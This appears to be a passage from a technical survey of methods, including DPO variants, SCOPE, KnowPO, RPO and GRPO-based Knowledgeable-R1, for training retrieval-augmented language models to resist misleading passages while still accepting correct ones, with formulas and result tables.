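Liu, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG*, argue that ordinary fine-tuning faces a trade-off whatever data it uses. A model gives each pair of tokens $x_i$ and $x_j$ in its input a score, $x_i^\top W x_j$, and turns the scores into shares of attention. Fine-tuning changes the weights $W$ by $\Delta W$, which adds $x_i^\top \Delta W x_j$ to each score. To filter noise, they argue, this addition has to be much lower for irrelevant tokens than for relevant ones, but to preserve how the model reads the relevant tokens, it has to be almost the same for all the relevant ones.

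They prove that if each relevant token's share of attention is to stay within a proportion $\epsilon$ of its ideal value, the additions for relevant tokens can differ by at most about

$$
\ln \frac{1}{1-\epsilon} .
$$

For a tolerance of 5%, that is 0.05. If the additions for two relevant tokens were 1 and 2, the ratio of attention between them would change by a factor of about 2.7. Their remedy is to pass each addition $x$ through a function that is steep near zero and flatter further out:

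$$
g(x) =
\begin{cases}
\max(\xi \tanh x,\; x) & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\
\min(\xi \tanh x,\; x) & \text{if } x < 0
\end{cases}
$$

With $\xi = 3$, additions of 1 and 2 become about 2.3 and 2.9, so the gap between two relevant tokens shrinks from 1 to about 0.6. Additions of −1 and 1 become about −2.3 and 2.3, so the gap between an irrelevant token and a relevant one grows from 2 to about 4.6.

Liu and colleagues tested this on five datasets by mixing gold passages with three distracting ones. With the question either before or after the passages, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 50.2% before training, 72.0% after ordinary LoRA and 74.2% with the new function. Ordinary LoRA still delivered most of the improvement, whatever trade-off it faces. The proof also treats the original attention pattern as ideal, although a model might learn a better one. Liu and colleagues reply that filtering and reasoning compete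 for the same limited capacity, but the experiments don't measure this competition separately.

The main tests had no condition with gold passages alone, so they can't show whether the extra 2.2 points came from better filtering or better reading. They also didn't test correct passages that conflicted with the model's memory. The trade-off in the proof concerns how well a model reads the relevant text after picking it out. This differs from overcorrection, where a model may read a passage well and still answer from memory.

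### NeuRIT and the cost of teaching silence

In *Where Does Robustness Live?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe another method, NeuRIT, which trains a model to say nothing when the passages are useless. They first look for neurons, the small units inside a model's layers, that respond strongly to relevant or irrelevant passages. In the first stage of training, they update 100 neurons associated with irrelevant passages so that the model ends its reply at once when it is given only such passages. In the second stage, they update all the neurons they identified, along with the three layers that contain the most neurons associated with irrelevant passages. This stage teaches the model to summarize the useful evidence in a mixed set of passages, using summaries written by GPT-4.1 mini as targets.

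They applied this to Llama-3-8B, then compared its accuracy on questions where the retrieved passages contained the answer and questions where they did not.

| Question set | Answer present, untuned | Answer present, NeuRIT | Answer absent, untuned | Answer absent, NeuRIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 79.2% | 86.7% | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| HotpotQA | 73.2% | 81.8% | 15.2% | 18.5% |
| SciQ | 71.1% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 20.4% |

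Accuracy rose in both conditions, so the complete method did not make the model worse overall at using correct passages. The first stage alone slightly lowered average accuracy on five question sets, from 62.1% for the untuned model to 61.2%, and accuracy fell on all five. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that training a model to stay silent can suppress useful evidence when it is mixed with noise. Adding the second stage raised the average to 68.5%. Without the first stage, the average was 66.4%, so learning to stay silent helped once the model also learned to extract evidence.

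The loss of 0.9 points is small, and at least part of it is probably due to silence rather than overcorrection. The test with answers present comes closer to measuring an acceptance rate, but it includes questions the model could have answered from memory.

In the same study, the published RetRobust model averaged 56.1% on seven question sets, while an untuned Llama-2-13B chat model averaged 59.9%. RetRobust was 7.6 points worse on Natural Questions and 1.5 points better on TriviaQA. Its lower average doesn't necessarily mean that training with noise taught it to distrust passages. Yoran and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 2 rather than the chat version and trained with one passage at a time, whereas Lee and colleagues supplied several. Their own comparison, between copies that differed only in their training passages, is better evidence about the effect of noise.

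*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), Yandex's report on an open-weight model with 80 billion parameters, describes HardMultiQA, a set of difficult factual questions in Russian. Yandex also uses the set to test robustness to distracting context, but the model's main score on it, 67.9%, measures factual knowledge rather than the use of retrieved passages. Yandex notes that the questions can also measure appropriate abstention separately from wrong answers, which a test of overcorrection must do too. Testing only resistance to distracting text can't show whether a model accepts a correct passage that contradicts its memory.

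### Supervision that favors the context

A developer can also push in the opposite direction and train a model to depend on its context more. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), since retitled *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, does this with a method called CINGS. Ordinary instruction tuning often asks a model to produce a factual response from the request alone, so the model has to draw the facts from its weights. CINGS puts a relevant context before the response. If $x$ is the request, $c$ the context and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of the response, the training loss is

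$$
L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) .
$$

The loss is computed only on the response. The model reads the context but isn't trained to predict it, so training does not directly push the model to memorize the facts in the context. The model can lower the loss by learning to take those facts from the context.

Training a model to take facts from its context could make it worse at recalling them unaided. This would be roughly the opposite of overcorrection, and it would matter when the retriever finds nothing useful. Mixing in examples without a context could limit this risk, but such examples again reward the model for using its memory.

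The benefit may also depend on which facts the contexts contain. Goyal and colleagues found that training on examples the model can answer without their context makes it rely less on context, so contexts that supply unfamiliar facts should work better than ones that repeat what the model knows.

*Faithfulness-QA* (2026) also provides data for training models to follow their context. A developer who uses such data to counter overcorrection should measure how well the model resists false passages as well as how often it accepts correct ones.

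## Preference training that balances rejecting and accepting passages

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a good answer. Preference training also gives it a bad answer to avoid, such as one copied from a misleading passage. This teaches resistance directly, but a model that learns to reject what a passage suggests may also do so when the passage is right. Sun and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B became severely worse at using correct passages in this way. They avoided the problem by changing the training pairs while keeping the same loss function.

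### The DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older approach, developers first train a separate reward model to score answers. They then train the language model to earn high scores while staying close to its starting point. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to input $x$, the language model that does this best is

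$$
\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.
$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes departures from it. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would require a sum over every possible answer, which is too expensive. Rafailov and colleagues therefore rearrange the formula to give the reward:

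$$
r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big].
$$

A preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. If both answers respond to the same input, $Z(x)$ cancels, and developers can train on the pairs without a reward model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

$$
L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),
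$$

averaged over all pairs. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, so $s(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The quantity $\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]$ is the margin, which measures how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer.

At the start of training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Sun and colleagues used, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the margin becomes 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. This effect is strongest for pairs with a negative margin and weakens as the margin grows.

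The loss measures change from the frozen copy, so it can fall while the preferred answer remains less likely than the rejected one. For example, suppose a model that has read a false passage gives the passage's answer a probability of 90% and its own remembered answer 1%. If training shifts the ratio tenfold toward the remembered answer, the loss falls, but the passage's answer is still nine times as likely. *RPO* (Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025) raises this objection to using DPO for RAG. The reverse can also happen, when an outdated answer that the model remembers strongly remains the more likely one even after training that favors the correct passage.

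The loss also doesn't determine how the model tells good answers from bad ones. If the rejected answer in every pair is the one the passage suggests, the model can widen the margin between preferred and rejected answers by making any answer a passage suggests less likely, even a correct one.

### Training on misleading text alone

Sun and colleagues built their preference pairs from the model's own responses. The rejected response was a wrong one the model wrote after reading the misleading text. The preferred response was normally the correct one it wrote when it saw only the question. If that response was missing, badly formed or wrong, they gave the model the misleading text again with a private note to help it, and used the resulting correct response. They removed the note from the training input and discarded responses that mentioned it.

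When these pairs included only misleading text as context, training on them raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy with misleading text from 54.4% to 63.3% but caused the 22-point drop described earlier in its accuracy with correct text. The model apparently learned to avoid whatever answer the text suggested.

Sun and colleagues instead interpret the loss as a sign of broad distrust of context. If the model did learn to avoid suggested answers, it avoided them only some of the time, because a model that always did so would have answered almost every question wrong when the text was correct. Researchers could test for this avoidance by checking whether the model's written reasoning names the suggested answer and then rejects it.

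Qwen3-4B lost far less, perhaps because it needed the text for so few questions. The source of the preferred responses may also have mattered. For Llama-3.2-3B, 887 of 2,360 (38%) came from runs with the private note, in which the model's input included the misleading text, compared with 82 of 1,393 (6%) for Qwen3-4B. Responses from these runs may openly reject the text's suggestion, and training on them could teach the model to write rejections. This second explanation is untested.

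### SCOPE's four versions of each pair

The remedy Sun and colleagues propose is SCOPE (Selective Context Preference Optimization). It uses the same pairs of responses but places each pair after four inputs, in which the question comes with misleading text, correct text, irrelevant text or no added text. Each version makes up a quarter of the training samples, so the loss is

$$
L_{\text{SCOPE}} = \tfrac14\left(L_{\text{misleading}} + L_{\text{correct}} + L_{\text{irrelevant}} + L_{\text{none}}\right),
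$$

where each term is the ordinary DPO loss.

One of MIST's test questions is how much the cheaper of two plans saves over 15 months. Plan A costs $16 a month, and Plan B costs $13 a month plus a $30 signup fee. The answer is $15, but the misleading text gives $45, which leaves out the fee. The untrained Qwen3-4B multiplies $3 by 15 and writes that the result matches the reference answer. In a training pair of this kind, that response would be rejected and a response that reaches $15 would be preferred.

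When training uses only misleading text, which suggests $45, a model can satisfy the objective by avoiding whatever answer the text suggests. When training also includes the correct text, which suggests $15, the same habit leads the model away from the preferred response and raises the loss. SCOPE therefore penalizes avoiding the suggested answer, a habit Llama-3.2-3B seems to have learned, but it still does not penalize ignoring the text altogether.

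The table gives each method's accuracy on MIST. The prompt warning involves no training and tells the model that the context may be unreliable.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, no text | Qwen3-4B, misleading | Qwen3-4B, correct | Llama-3.2-3B, no text | Llama-3.2-3B, misleading | Llama-3.2-3B, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 62.5% | 98.1% | 69.5% | 54.4% | 78.5% |
| Prompt warning | 92.8% | 80.2% | 96.5% | 69.0% | 62.0% | 77.2% |
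| SFT on all four versions | 93.4% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 67.5% | 61.7% | 73.5% |
| DPO on misleading text only | 91.7% | 80.5% | 95.4% | 70.9% | 63.3% | 56.4% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 93.2% | 80.3% | 95.9% | 63.0% | 51.7% | 73.7% |
| SCOPE | 95.0% | 80.7% | 98.1% | 72.0% | 63.1% | 80.0% |

SCOPE made Llama-3.2-3B as resistant to misleading text as misleading-only DPO did, without DPO's loss of accuracy on correct text. It was the only method that did not lower accuracy with correct text for either Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen3-4B. With SCOPE, the share of right answers that misleading text overturned fell from 31.5% to 20.6% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 35.0% to 16.3% for Qwen3-4B.

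However, SCOPE's advantage over the simpler methods is small. On Qwen3-4B, a warning in the prompt achieved nearly all of the gain in resistance and reduced performance with correct text by only 1.6 points. On Llama-3.2-3B, SCOPE beat the warning by 1.1 points with misleading text and 2.8 with correct text. Sun and colleagues trained each version with one random seed, and the uncertainties they give for the competing methods are approximate, so differences this small might not appear again if the experiment were repeated.

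The comparison with misleading-only DPO also doesn't control for repetition. Both methods ran for 300 training steps, but only a quarter of SCOPE's samples had misleading text, so misleading-only DPO trained on each misleading pair about four times as often. Some of Llama-3.2-3B's loss may come from this repetition, and a run with a quarter of the steps would show how much.

After SCOPE training, Llama-3.2-3B seems about as likely to accept corrections as before. Correct text raised its accuracy by 9 points before training and 8 points after. Assuming the model kept 95% of its unaided right answers when given correct text, its acceptance rate was about 41% both before and after training. This result would differ if training had changed the 95% share.

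Before SCOPE training, misleading text presented as a retrieved document overturned 52.0% of Qwen3-4B's right answers and 45.1% of Llama-3.2-3B's. After training, it still overturned 24.7% and 29.9%. Supposed answer keys misled both models most before training, and SCOPE halved their effect on both. It also roughly halved the effect of a user's stated belief on Qwen3-4B, from 14.3% to 6.8%.

### Ablations and transfer

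To find out which parts of SCOPE matter, Sun and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained Qwen3-4B again.

| Training pairs | Misleading text | Correct text | Right answers overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four versions | 80.7% | 98.1% | 16.3% |
| Without correct-text pairs | 79.7% | 96.6% | 15.7% |
| Without irrelevant-text pairs | 79.6% | 96.9% | 16.6% |
| Without no-text pairs | 79.1% | 97.1% | 17.0% |
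| Misleading-text pairs only | 80.5% | 95.4% | 19.1% |
| Unmatched, random pairs | 72.7% | 97.7% | 23.6% |

Matching the responses to the question mattered most for resistance. Removing the correct-text pairs lowered accuracy with correct text by 1.5 points, but removing either of the other two controls lowered it by at least 1.0, so the correct-text pairs were not clearly more important than the rest on Qwen3-4B. That model is also a poor test of their importance because it barely overcorrected to begin with. Training Llama-3.2-3B without the correct-text pairs would show whether they prevented its 22-point loss.

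Sun and colleagues also tested the trained models on 300 questions from each of three outside benchmarks. GSM-IC adds an irrelevant sentence to math problems, GSM-Plus alters the problems, and the sycophancy questions test whether a model repeats a user's mistaken belief. SCOPE raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on GSM-IC from 80.7% to 90.7%. The other gains, for both models, were at most 3.3 points, about what chance could produce with 300 questions.

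These benchmarks don't test whether a model uses correct evidence added to the question, so they would not have revealed overcorrection. The Llama-3.2-3B trained only on misleading text scored 90.0% on GSM-IC, almost the same as the SCOPE version. A developer who saw only that result could have deployed a model that performs worse when given correct text.

### How often SCOPE's correct text is a correction

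Sun and colleagues describe their training questions as ones the model answers correctly by itself. If so, the correct text would never correct the model's answer. In their appendix, however, they allow a response written with the private note when the unaided response was wrong.

The 82 exceptions for Qwen3-4B are too few to change much. Even if the model answered all of them wrongly on its own, only 1.5% of the training samples would contain correct text that fixed a wrong answer. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 887 exceptions could bring the share to 9.4%. The true figures are probably lower, since some of the unaided responses were missing or badly formed rather than wrong.

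Even these exceptions only indirectly train models to accept corrections. Suppose a model remembers Biden as the Democratic nominee, and a misleading text has led it to answer Kelly. SCOPE would train the model to prefer Harris over Kelly in all four versions, including the one with a correct report about Harris. This pair doesn't directly lower the probability of Biden, the outdated answer that the model needs to abandon. The version without added text also trains the model to answer Harris from memory, after which the report no longer corrects what the model remembers.

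To teach a model to accept changed facts, the training data need pairs in which the passage's answer beats the remembered one.

### KnowPO's three kinds of pair

KnowPO, which Zhang and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in April 2025, includes such pairs. *KaPO* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier version. The method trains against both contextual ignorance, in which a model answers from memory despite a usable passage, and contextual overinclusion, in which it takes a wrong answer from the passages. The three kinds of pair are easiest to see with the older model that remembers Biden.

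| Passages supplied | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reports that Harris is the nominee | Harris | Biden | Contextual ignorance |
| One reports that Harris is the nominee | Harris | Kelly, a possible running mate | Contextual overinclusion |
| None answers the question | Biden | Humphrey, from a passage about 1968 | Contextual overinclusion |

Every input has four passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset in which people marked whether a passage answers a question. In a conflict set, one passage answers the question, one covers the same topic without answering it, and two cover other topics. An irrelevant set has two passages on related topics and two random ones. The model therefore has to both find the useful passage and decide whether to follow it. Zhang and colleagues first fine-tune the model on the preferred answers and then apply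 DPO.

Pairs that reject Biden teach the model to use passages, and pairs that reject Humphrey teach it to ignore them. Zhang and colleagues use equal numbers of each. To test this choice, they trained Baichuan2-7B with seven ratios of passage-using to passage-ignoring pairs, from 1:5 to 5:1. As the ratio rose above 1:1, the model's use of conflicting passages improved by smaller and smaller amounts, while its resistance to irrelevant passages fell faster. Below 1:1, the pattern reversed.

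Training on equal numbers of examples of rejecting and accepting passages is a sensible compromise if both abilities matter equally, but the best ratio depends on the system. A developer whose retriever rarely returns irrelevant passages might accept a model that is more easily distracted by them if it makes better use of the relevant ones.

The next table gives results on the SQuAD 2.0 test questions, using KnowPO's measures of adherence to conflicting passages and robustness to irrelevant ones.

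| Training | Baichuan2-7B, adherence | Baichuan2-7B, robustness | Llama-2-13B, adherence | Llama-2-13B, robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 9.8% | 52.7% | 12.0% |
| KAFT | 58.8% | 21.4% | 65.7% | 34.3% |
| KnowPO, fine-tuning only | 71.1% | 36.5% | 76.0% | 42.9% |
| KnowPO, DPO only | 69.4% | 37.5% | 74.7% | 42.9% |
| KnowPO, both stages | 80.6% | 38.8% | 76.1% | 44.6% |
| KnowPO, unequal lengths | 54.5% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 50.3% |

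KnowPO made models better at both ignoring irrelevant passages and using relevant ones. Adding the preference stage (DPO) after fine-tuning raised adherence by 9.6 points for Baichuan2-7B but by only 0.2 for Llama-2-13B, where most of the benefit came from the training examples themselves. Both models still changed their answers more than half the time when given only irrelevant passages.

### How response length can cause overcorrection

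The last row of the table shows a model overcorrecting because of how its training answers were written. In the first version of Zhang and colleagues' data, answers from memory were long and well formed, and began by explaining that the supplied passages did not answer the question. Answers taken from a conflicting passage were short. DPO taught the models to favor long responses, and so to favor answering from memory.

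For Baichuan2-7B, the unequal lengths cut adherence from 80.6% to 54.5% and raised robustness from 38.8% to 43.5%. This version would have ranked first in a test with only irrelevant passages, but on conflicts it did worse than both KAFT and the version with fine-tuning alone. Llama-2-13B likewise lost 14.8 points of adherence and gained 5.7 points of robustness.

The DPO loss makes it easy for a model to widen the margin between preferred and rejected responses without judging the passages. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so small changes add up over a long response. If training makes every token 5% more likely, the log-probability of a 30-token response rises by about 1.5, compared with 0.3 for a 6-token response. When the preferred responses are usually longer, a general shift toward their style is enough to widen the margin.

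Zhang and colleagues fixed the problem by rewriting all the answers in a standard format, with preferred and rejected answers about equal in average length. In this format, an answer from a passage begins with a phrase about relying on the supplied knowledge and the model's own understanding. A developer who sees overcorrection after preference training should therefore compare the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers before concluding that the bad passages caused it.

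### What KnowPO teaches about false passages

KnowPO achieves high adherence, but it also rewards models for following false passages. When a conflicting passage contains a false answer invented by GPT-4, KnowPO treats that answer as the preferred one. If someone edited a report to name Buttigieg as the nominee, KnowPO would train a model to answer Buttigieg, even if the model would correctly answer Harris without the report.

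KnowPO also weakens one of the model's few defenses against false passages. Before training, Baichuan2-7B was less likely to follow a passage that contradicted an answer to which it assigned a high probability. KnowPO made this tendency much weaker. That helps when the high-probability answer is outdated, but Zhang and colleagues measured the change on the RGB dataset, where every conflicting passage is false.

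The effect carried over to medicine, which the training data did not target. On questions from CMB, a Chinese medical benchmark, Baichuan2-7B's adherence rose from 58.7% to 96.2%, while its robustness reached only 24.1%. A model like this suits a hospital that closely controls its documents, but it would be dangerous with passages from the open web.

KnowPO mainly changed how the models used passages, and they did not appear to memorize the false answers. When Zhang and colleagues later asked the questions without passages, the models gave those answers less than 5% of the time.

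### Labeling conflicts by which answer is true

For RPO (Retrieval Preference Optimization), Yan and colleagues have the model answer each question with and without retrieved passages. They keep the questions on which exactly one of the two answers is correct, and mark that answer as preferred. The data therefore include both questions where a passage containing the answer corrected the model's mistake and questions where the passages turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

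They first fine-tune the model on such conflicts, then repeat the selection with the fine-tuned model so that the preference pairs reflect the mistakes it still makes.

Yan and colleagues also change the loss. They point out that the remembered answer comes from the question alone, while the other comes from the question and passages together. These inputs have different values of $Z$, so the $Z$ terms no longer cancel. Developers can avoid this by placing both answers after the same passages, as SCOPE and KnowPO do. But the remembered answer may then start out so unlikely that, when it is the preferred answer, training raises its probability and still leaves it below that of the rejected answer.

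RPO keeps both answers after the same passages $D$ and adds a term for the passages themselves. If $m$ is the ordinary DPO margin and $|D|$ the length of the passages, the loss is

$$
L_{\text{RPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(m \pm \frac{\beta}{|D|}\log \frac{\pi_\theta(D \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(D \mid x)}\right).
$$

The sign is positive when the answer based on the passages is correct and negative when the remembered answer is correct. Training therefore makes helpful passages more probable given the question and harmful ones less probable. Yan and colleagues intend this to teach the model to assess passages while it answers, without a separate filter. One drawback is that the model can lower the loss by changing the probability it assigns to a passage without changing its answer.

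RPO improved accuracy over ordinary RAG by 4% to 10% on four question sets. Overall accuracy counts both accepted corrections and resisted errors, so the gain could come mostly from one of them. The selection rule also doesn't make the two groups equal in size, so the model may learn to follow passages in general if most retrieved passages are right.

The three methods differ most clearly in the answer they prefer in each case.

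| Case | SCOPE | KnowPO | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | The shared right answer | Not included | Not included |
| Memory right, passage wrong | The remembered answer | The passage's false answer | The remembered answer |
| Memory wrong, passage right | The passage's answer, but in few examples | The passage's answer | The passage's answer |
| Both wrong | The right answer, in few examples | The passage's false answer | Not included |

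RPO covers the two cases that matter most for selective trust, but a model trained only on those cases gets no training in accepting a passage that confirms its memory. Combining RPO's selection rule with SCOPE's correct and irrelevant texts would add that training, but the combination would still need testing on each case separately.

### Resisting and accepting persuasion

Preference training on conversations gives more direct evidence about balance, because Stengel-Eskin and colleagues measured separately how often models accepted right arguments and rejected wrong ones. Training only on resistance made all three of their models accept fewer right arguments. Two were the Llama models discussed earlier. In the third, Mistral-7B, acceptance fell from 65.6% to 22.4%. When Mistral-7B was trained on equal numbers of resistance and acceptance examples, its acceptance was 59.2%, and its rejection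 of wrong arguments still rose from 25.3% to 53.0%.

To produce the preference pairs, two models continued the same dialogue in several ways. Each reply was scored by whether its answer was correct and by how many correct answers followed from it. A reply that only disagreed could therefore be preferred if it led to correct answers later in the dialogue. Examples of resistance were more common than examples of acceptance, so some were discarded to equalize the numbers before applying DPO.

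Balanced training made the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, better at both accepting right arguments and rejecting wrong ones. Its acceptance rate rose from 61.5% to 68.7%, and its rejection rate from 54.5% to 80.4%. Training only on acceptance raised the acceptance rate to 66.2% but cut the rejection rate to 41.7%.

Testing only for resistance would have favored the wrong model, the one trained only to resist. When an adversary argued for false claims over several turns, Llama-3.1-70B adopted them 60.8% of the time before training, 22.7% after balanced training and 15.1% after resistance-only training, though the resistance-only figure varied widely between training runs.

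*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found a similar problem with supervised fine-tuning. For 1,000 questions that the models had first answered incorrectly, a simulated user gave the right answer but added, "I am not sure." Models fine-tuned to resist sycophancy accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these corrections. Llama 2 accepted 75.2% when prompted to reason step by step, although that prompt did little to prevent sycophancy. Because the user expressed doubt and gave no evidence, these low acceptance rates are weaker evidence of overcorrection than the rejection of a well-sourced passage would be.

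## Reinforcement learning with rewards for both memory and context

Preference methods such as SCOPE choose the good and bad answers before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training, and a program or another model scores them, usually by whether they match a reference answer. This score doesn't depend on whether an answer came from memory or a passage, so a model can get full reward on every question it already knows the answer to while ignoring the passages. Knowledgeable-R1 adds a separate reward for correct answers from memory, while CANOE and CTRL-RAG favor answers that come from the passage.

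### How GRPO compares answers

All three methods use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024 for training models in mathematics. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same input, and each answer $i$ receives a reward $R_i$, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its advantage is the distance between that reward and the group's average $\mu$, in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

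$$
A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}
$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *CTRL-RAG*, give an objective equivalent to

$$
J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1 + \dots + L_G}{G} - \kappa D_{KL}\right], \qquad L_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar\rho_{i,t}A_i\big).
$$

$L_i$ is the contribution of answer $i$, $n_i$ is its length in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the new probability of its token $t$ divided by the old one. The bar means the ratio is clipped to stay between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, which limits each update. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, raising a good token's probability by more than 20% in one step doesn't increase the objective any further. $D_{KL}$ measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty for moving. Some versions,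 including Knowledgeable-R1's, leave out the penalty.

If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 1, their average is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of +0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

This limits how well GRPO can train a model to resist false passages. Suppose a model names Harris as the nominee from memory but answers Biden every time it is given an old article. All the answers in the group get the same reward, so training can't push the model back toward Harris.

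### Memory answers in Knowledgeable-R1

Knowledgeable-R1, the method in the ICLR 2026 paper *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, supplies the missing answers. For each question, the model writes 16 answers without a passage (memory answers) and 16 with one (context answers). Training then uses every memory answer twice, first after the question alone and then after the question and the passage together. The second use only changes how likely the model is to produce the same text when the passage is in the input, so the model doesn't write any new answers for it.

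| Answer | Input | Local advantage | Global advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory answer | Question | Against other memory answers | None |
| Context answer | Question and passage | Against other context answers | Against both kinds |
| Memory answer, reused | Question and passage | None | Against both kinds |

Both advantages use the GRPO formula and differ only in the group that supplies the average and standard deviation. A context answer's total advantage is the sum of its two advantages, so a correct context answer gains more than a correct memory answer. The researchers introduce this difference to prevent overcorrection, reasoning that passages are often more up to date than the model.

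Another part of the method favors memory. Passages help on many training questions, so the reused memory answers collect many penalties, and the model could stop falling back on its memory altogether. The researchers therefore multiply their negative advantages by a factor $\beta$, which has nothing to do with the $\beta$ in DPO:

$$
T(A) =
\begin{cases}
A & \text{if } A > 0 \\
\beta A & \text{if } A \le 0
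\end{cases}
$$

They recalculate $\beta$ for each batch and keep it between 0.01 and 1:

$$
\beta = \text{clip}\left(\frac{S_c - S_+}{S_-},\ 0.01,\ 1\right)
$$

$S_c$ is the sum of the context answers' advantages, while $S_+$ and $S_-$ are the sums of the reused memory answers' positive and negative advantages. Within each group, the local advantages add up to zero, and so do the global ones. For a batch of whole groups, the fraction therefore simplifies to $2S_+/|S_-| - 1$, so $\beta$ falls to its minimum whenever $S_+$ is no more than about half of $|S_-|$. On one of the training sets, $\beta$ started at 0.23 and reached 0.01 by the eighth step.

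### One update, worked through

Suppose an older model's memory has Biden as the nominee, and the model is given a correct report that the nominee is Harris. Its four context answers are Harris, Harris, Biden and Harris, which score 1, 1, 0 and 1. Its four memory answers are all Biden, and each scores 0.

The eight answers average 0.375, with a population standard deviation of 0.484. The context answers alone average 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.433, as before.

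| Answer | Local advantage | Global advantage | Total at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context answer, Harris | +0.577 | +1.291 | +1.87 |
| Context answer, Biden | −1.732 | −0.775 | −2.51 |
| Memory answer after the passage, Biden | None | −0.775 | −0.008 |
| Memory answer after the question alone, Biden | 0 | None | 0 |

The model still learns to prefer Harris when the report is in its context. It also gets a large penalty for the Biden answer it wrote with the report, because $\beta$ doesn't apply to context answers. But the four reused memory answers, which would have added a combined penalty of 3.1, now add only 0.03.

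If the model answers Harris from memory but an old article leads it to answer Biden all four times with the context, the scores are reversed, so each memory answer gets an advantage of +1 and each context answer gets −1. Plain GRPO would have provided no training signal from this question.

The two examples show how the method could cause overcorrection. Suppose a batch has three questions like the first for every one like the second. The memory answers' gains are then less than half their penalties, so $\beta$ is 0.01. Right memory answers keep their full reward of +1, while wrong ones receive almost no penalty. The reused answers therefore push the model toward its memory, even though its memory was wrong on three questions out of four, and only the context answers counteract this. If the batch had equal numbers of both kinds of question, $\beta$ would be 1 and wrong memory answers would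 keep their full penalty.

### Results in the four cases

The researchers trained and tested on ConFiQA, using equal numbers of correct and false passages. They rewarded the true answer, whereas ConFiQA's own scoring rewards the passage's answer. They mainly compared their method with plain GRPO, which used the same data and the same number of answers per question but generated every answer with the passage. The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on single-hop questions, which take one step to answer, and on the multi-conflict set, where questions take several steps and false passages contain several altered facts.

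| Case | Multi-conflict, GRPO | Multi-conflict, Knowledgeable-R1 | Single-hop, GRPO | Single-hop, Knowledgeable-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 93.15% | 95.21% | 97.28% | 97.83% |
| Memory right, passage wrong | 46.50% | 79.62% | 62.50% | 66.00% |
| Memory wrong, passage right | 72.20% | 69.06% | 72.04% | 73.05% |
| Both wrong | 10.42% | 22.62% | 8.59% | 11.93% |

The original table's heading refers to the multi-hop set ("MR"), but the table's figures match the results elsewhere in the paper for the multi-conflict set ("MC").

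On the multi-conflict set, Knowledgeable-R1 resisted false passages far better than GRPO but accepted slightly fewer corrections. Judging by the percentages, it kept 52 more of 157 correct memories than GRPO did and missed 14 more of 446 corrections. The 14-question difference could be due to chance. On single-hop questions, Knowledgeable-R1 accepted four more corrections than GRPO out of 397.

The factor $\beta$ accounts for most of the extra resistance to wrong passages and for the small loss in acceptance of correct ones. Removing it lowered accuracy on the multi-conflict set from 79.62% to 52.23% where only memory was right, but raised it from 69.06% to 72.65% where only the passage was right. On single-hop questions, removing it lowered resistance by 12.5 points and raised acceptance by 1.5 points.

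The cases reflect what the model knew before training, but training changed what it knew. On multi-hop questions, the trained model's unaided accuracy was about 8 to 11 points higher than the original model's. This helps explain how the trained model could be right when its original memory and the passage were both wrong. It also means some of the accepted corrections may be answers the model had learned to recall.

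### The claim of no degradation

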